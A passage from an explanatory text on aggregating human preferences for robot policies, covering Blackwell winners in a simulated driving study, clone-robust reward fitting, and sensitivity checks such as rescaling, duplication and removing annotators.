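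This explanation is plausible, and PrefMoE's larger lead with 100 annotators than with 10 supports it. But it remains a hypothesis. The human annotators may also have made more mistakes than the simulated ones, or judged the videos by things missing from the robot's record of its state. Zhou and Biyik got better results on recordings from real robot arms, where the "preferred" trajectory was the one that succeeded at the task. Real robot data are therefore less likely to have been the problem. This doesn't show that disagreement was the cause, though, because success labels also avoid human judges' lapses of attention and odd criteria.

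The owner could test the hypothesis by generating synthetic answers from two simulated groups with conflicting rewards, keeping everything else the same. If the scores fell as far as they did with the crowd, disagreement alone could explain the result. With real people, the owner could fit a separate reward to each annotator who has answered enough questions. If people's goals differ, these rewards should predict each person's held-out answers better than the pooled reward does.

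### Asking people to judge how a car drives

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, asked people to judge finished behaviour. They began by questioning maximal lotteries, which they call von Neumann winners. A maximal lottery treats a mixture of two policies as the average of its parts, so a mixture can never beat both. But people might prefer a mixture that is acceptably fast and comfortable to both a slow, comfortable car and a fast, uncomfortable one.

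They therefore asked for a separate comparison on each criterion. Let $z(\pi,\pi')$ list the share of people who prefer policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ on each one. The designer picks a *target set* $S$ of acceptable lists, for example all those in which every share is at least 40%. The *Blackwell winner*, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the mixture that stays closest to the target set against its worst opponent:

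$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi'}\operatorname{dist}\big(z(\pi,\pi'),S\big).$$

With a single criterion and a target of at least 50%, the Blackwell winner is the maximal lottery. A suitable target set can also reproduce any weighted average of the criteria, but some Blackwell winners don't correspond to any weighting. If the target set $S$ is convex, finding the winner is a convex optimisation problem. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the number of criteria and with the square of the number of policies.

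The study used a simulated car with five driving policies: slow, fast, cautious, opportunistic, and one drawn towards other cars and obstacles. The car drove on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. In the first phase, 50 people recruited online compared all ten pairs of policies. They said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which they preferred overall. The cautious policy beat each of the others on overall preference, with 57% to 75% of the votes. It also won under all nine weightings of the criteria that the researchers tried.

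Bhatia and colleagues fixed two target sets before collecting any data. The first required a minimum share for each criterion, with the highest minimum for collision risk. Its Blackwell winner was a broad mixture of all five policies. The second required a share of at least 25% on every criterion and a combined share of at least 90% for low aggression and low collision risk. Its winner was 65% opportunistic and 31% cautious, with a little of the other three. The car carried out a mixture by drawing a new policy every 18 steps.

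In the second phase, 41 people compared the two mixtures with the original policies. The first mixture lost to the cautious policy, which 71% preferred. The second beat the cautious policy with 66% of the votes ($p=0.0298$) but roughly tied with the opportunistic policy at 51%. The researchers conclude that this supports their approach. The evidence is fairly weak because a win for either mixture would have counted as support, and doubling the p-value to allow for the two attempts gives about 0.06.

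The published data also allow a check on the model itself. It assumes that on each separate criterion, though not overall, a mixture scores the average of its parts. The shares from the first phase therefore predict how the second mixture should have done against the cautious policy:

| Share preferring the second mixture to the cautious policy | Average of its parts | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
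| Less aggressive | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 71% |
| Less collision risk | 45% | 59% |
| Overall | 42% | 66% |

Only the prediction for quickness is close. The mixture did better overall than averaging predicts, as Bhatia and colleagues expected, but it also did better on criteria where their model assumes averaging works. One possible reason is that a car that changes policy every 18 steps drives in a new way, unlike a car that follows one randomly drawn policy for the whole trip. Another is that the two phases may have involved different people. The researchers limited both phases to people in the United States and started them at the same time on the same day of the week, but they couldn't ensure that the same people took part. All participants judged short animations rather than actual rides in the car.

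Later work has given maximal lotteries a stronger theoretical basis, including the guarantee by Gölz and colleagues on average utility. But that guarantee also assumes that a mixture is worth the average of its parts. An owner who plans to mix routes should therefore show people the mixture itself, such as a week of deliveries, as well as the separate routes.

### Rescaling one person's rewards

These tests don't show how much the robot's policy depends on an assumed scale, a list of options or a single person. The owner can find out by changing one of these at a time and recomputing the policy, which doesn't require knowing anyone's true utilities.

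To check the scale, the owner multiplies one person's inferred rewards by a range of factors, leaves everyone else's alone, and sees whether the policy changes. The owner repeats this for each of the others, and also for whole groups, because a mistake about $\beta$ may affect everyone who used the same awkward joystick. The policy fails this check if it changes at a factor the owner has no good reason to rule out.

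With the table's utilities and the sum as the welfare function, the robot takes route A. It switches to B if we multiply the utilities of one member of group Y by more than 2, or those of the whole group by more than 1.5. Multiplying the utilities of a single member of group X by any positive number doesn't change the route. If the owner uses the minimum instead, the robot takes B, and rescaling any one person's utilities doesn't change that. But subtracting 0.8 from all the utilities of one member of group X switches the robot to A. An owner who uses the minimum should therefore also try adding and subtracting constants.

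Rules based on rankings always pass this check, and so does the Nash product if the fallback's utility is rescaled too. For these rules, passing is therefore no evidence that the policy suits people.

### Duplicating an option

The owner copies an option, or a batch of similar trajectories, gives the copies the same win rates as the originals, and fits the reward again. The method fails this check if the new reward ranks the originals in a different order or the robot changes its behaviour.

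Pooled comparisons can fail this check in the building. At $\beta=4$, route A has a summed win rate of 1.267 and B has 1.251, so the robot takes A. If route C is listed twice, the totals become 1.980 for A and 2.056 for B, so the robot takes B, even though nobody's preferences have changed and all five people like C less than B. B wins 81% of its comparisons with C and A wins 71%, so each extra copy of C adds more to B's total. The max-quantile rule also fails this check, as the earlier example of listing routes twice showed.

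Near-copies are likely in robot data, because a robot that uses the same corridor every morning records almost the same trajectory each time. Procaccia and colleagues call a learning method *robust to approximate clones* if the change in learned rewards from adding a near-copy of an option can be made as small as desired by making the copy close enough to the original. They require this only when the win rates in the data match the true ones, since with few answers a near-copy can provide useful new information. They prove that the standard fit isn't robust, using an example of three groups whose preferences form a cycle. The fit gives one option a reward of 1.59 and a second option 1.50, but when a third option is copied, the first gets 2.04 and the second gets 2.14.

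Merging exact copies before fitting would solve the problem for exact copies only. For near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues instead give each option $x$ a weight $w_x$, which is the share of all possible options that are closer to $x$ than to any other option in the data. The rewards then minimise

$$-\sum_{x,y}w_xw_y\,p(x,y)\log\sigma(r_x-r_y)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w_x r_x^2,$$

where the last term keeps the rewards from growing without limit. This fit ranks options by their *weighted* average win rate. If the three routes start with a weight of one third each, two copies of C get one sixth each, and A stays ahead of B.

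Suppose two features describe every run and the possible runs fill a unit square. The data contain runs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the last run at (0.9, 1), the near-copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the weight of the run at (1, 1) falls to 0.025. Together they have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the original run had alone, and the other two weights fall only slightly. If everyone's rewards change gradually with the features, adding the near-copy also changes the fitted rewards little.

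In a case study, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance descriptions had the highest average reward in the original data, but art descriptions did after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-copies. The researchers say they chose this case to illustrate the problem, and that it doesn't show how common clones are in practice.

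For a robot, the method replaces the problem of listing trajectories with the problem of defining the distance between them. Changing the units for noise can change which trajectories are neighbours, and therefore their weights. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a possible trajectory, although other choices gave similar results in the case study. Two runs may have almost identical features even though only one of them clips a desk. Even when the weighting works well, it stabilises the pooled reward but does not make it an average of people's utilities.

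### Removing people and changing the rule

The owner can also remove one person's data and repeat the whole process to see whether the policy changes. The repeat should include the reward inference, because a method that shares features or clusters between people may have used that person's answers to estimate everyone else's rewards. Under the Borda count, B beats A by 7 points to 6, but without one member of group Y, A beats B by 6 to 5. In a group of five, one person can reasonably decide a close vote. If one person out of 300 changes the policy, the owner should check whether that person's rewards are on an inflated scale, whether they answered far more questions than the others, or whether they exaggerated.

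Removing a whole group can reveal the opposite problem, that its answers made no difference to the result. If the robot sums the utilities in the table, it takes route A with or without group Y, so the group's members may fairly ask why they spent time answering.

The owner can test how much the result depends on the choice of welfare function by keeping the inferred rewards fixed and computing the best policy under the sum, the minimum, the product and at least one voting rule. In the building, A is best under the sum and plurality, B is best under the minimum and the Borda count, and the max-quantile rule gives a mix of the two. None of these rules uses C. The owner can therefore reject C with some confidence, but has to defend the choice between A and B as a value judgement.

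Agreement between rules is useful evidence only if the rules make different assumptions. The three normalisations all favoured B, but each removed the same difference in how much people had at stake. In the driving study, two target sets disagreed even with the same answers and method. One produced a mixture that lost to the cautious policy, and the other produced one that beat it. Bhatia and colleagues leave the choice of target set to the designer and warn that a poor choice could lead to unexpected behaviour.

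### Reporting each group before the average

Before calculating any average, the owner should report how well the policy serves each group on that group's own scale. In this table, 0% is a person's worst route and 100% is their best:

| | Group X | Group Y | Average of all five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Always B | 70% | 100% | 82% |
| 24% A, 76% B | 77% | 76% | 77% |

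The last column requires comparing people with one another, but the group columns require this only if someone adds them up. A policy fails this check if one group is close to 0% while the average looks acceptable, as happens with always taking A. If the members of a group differ, the owner should also report the lowest figure within that group.

These percentages come from inferred rewards, which may be wrong, so the owner should also ask each group about the finished robot. The driving study reports what share of people preferred each car, but not who they were. Of the 41 people in the second phase, 14 preferred the cautious policy to the mixture that beat it. They might consistently find the mixture dangerous, or they might have seen little difference and would answer differently the next day. Asking the same people again, with a "no preference" button, would help tell these cases apart.
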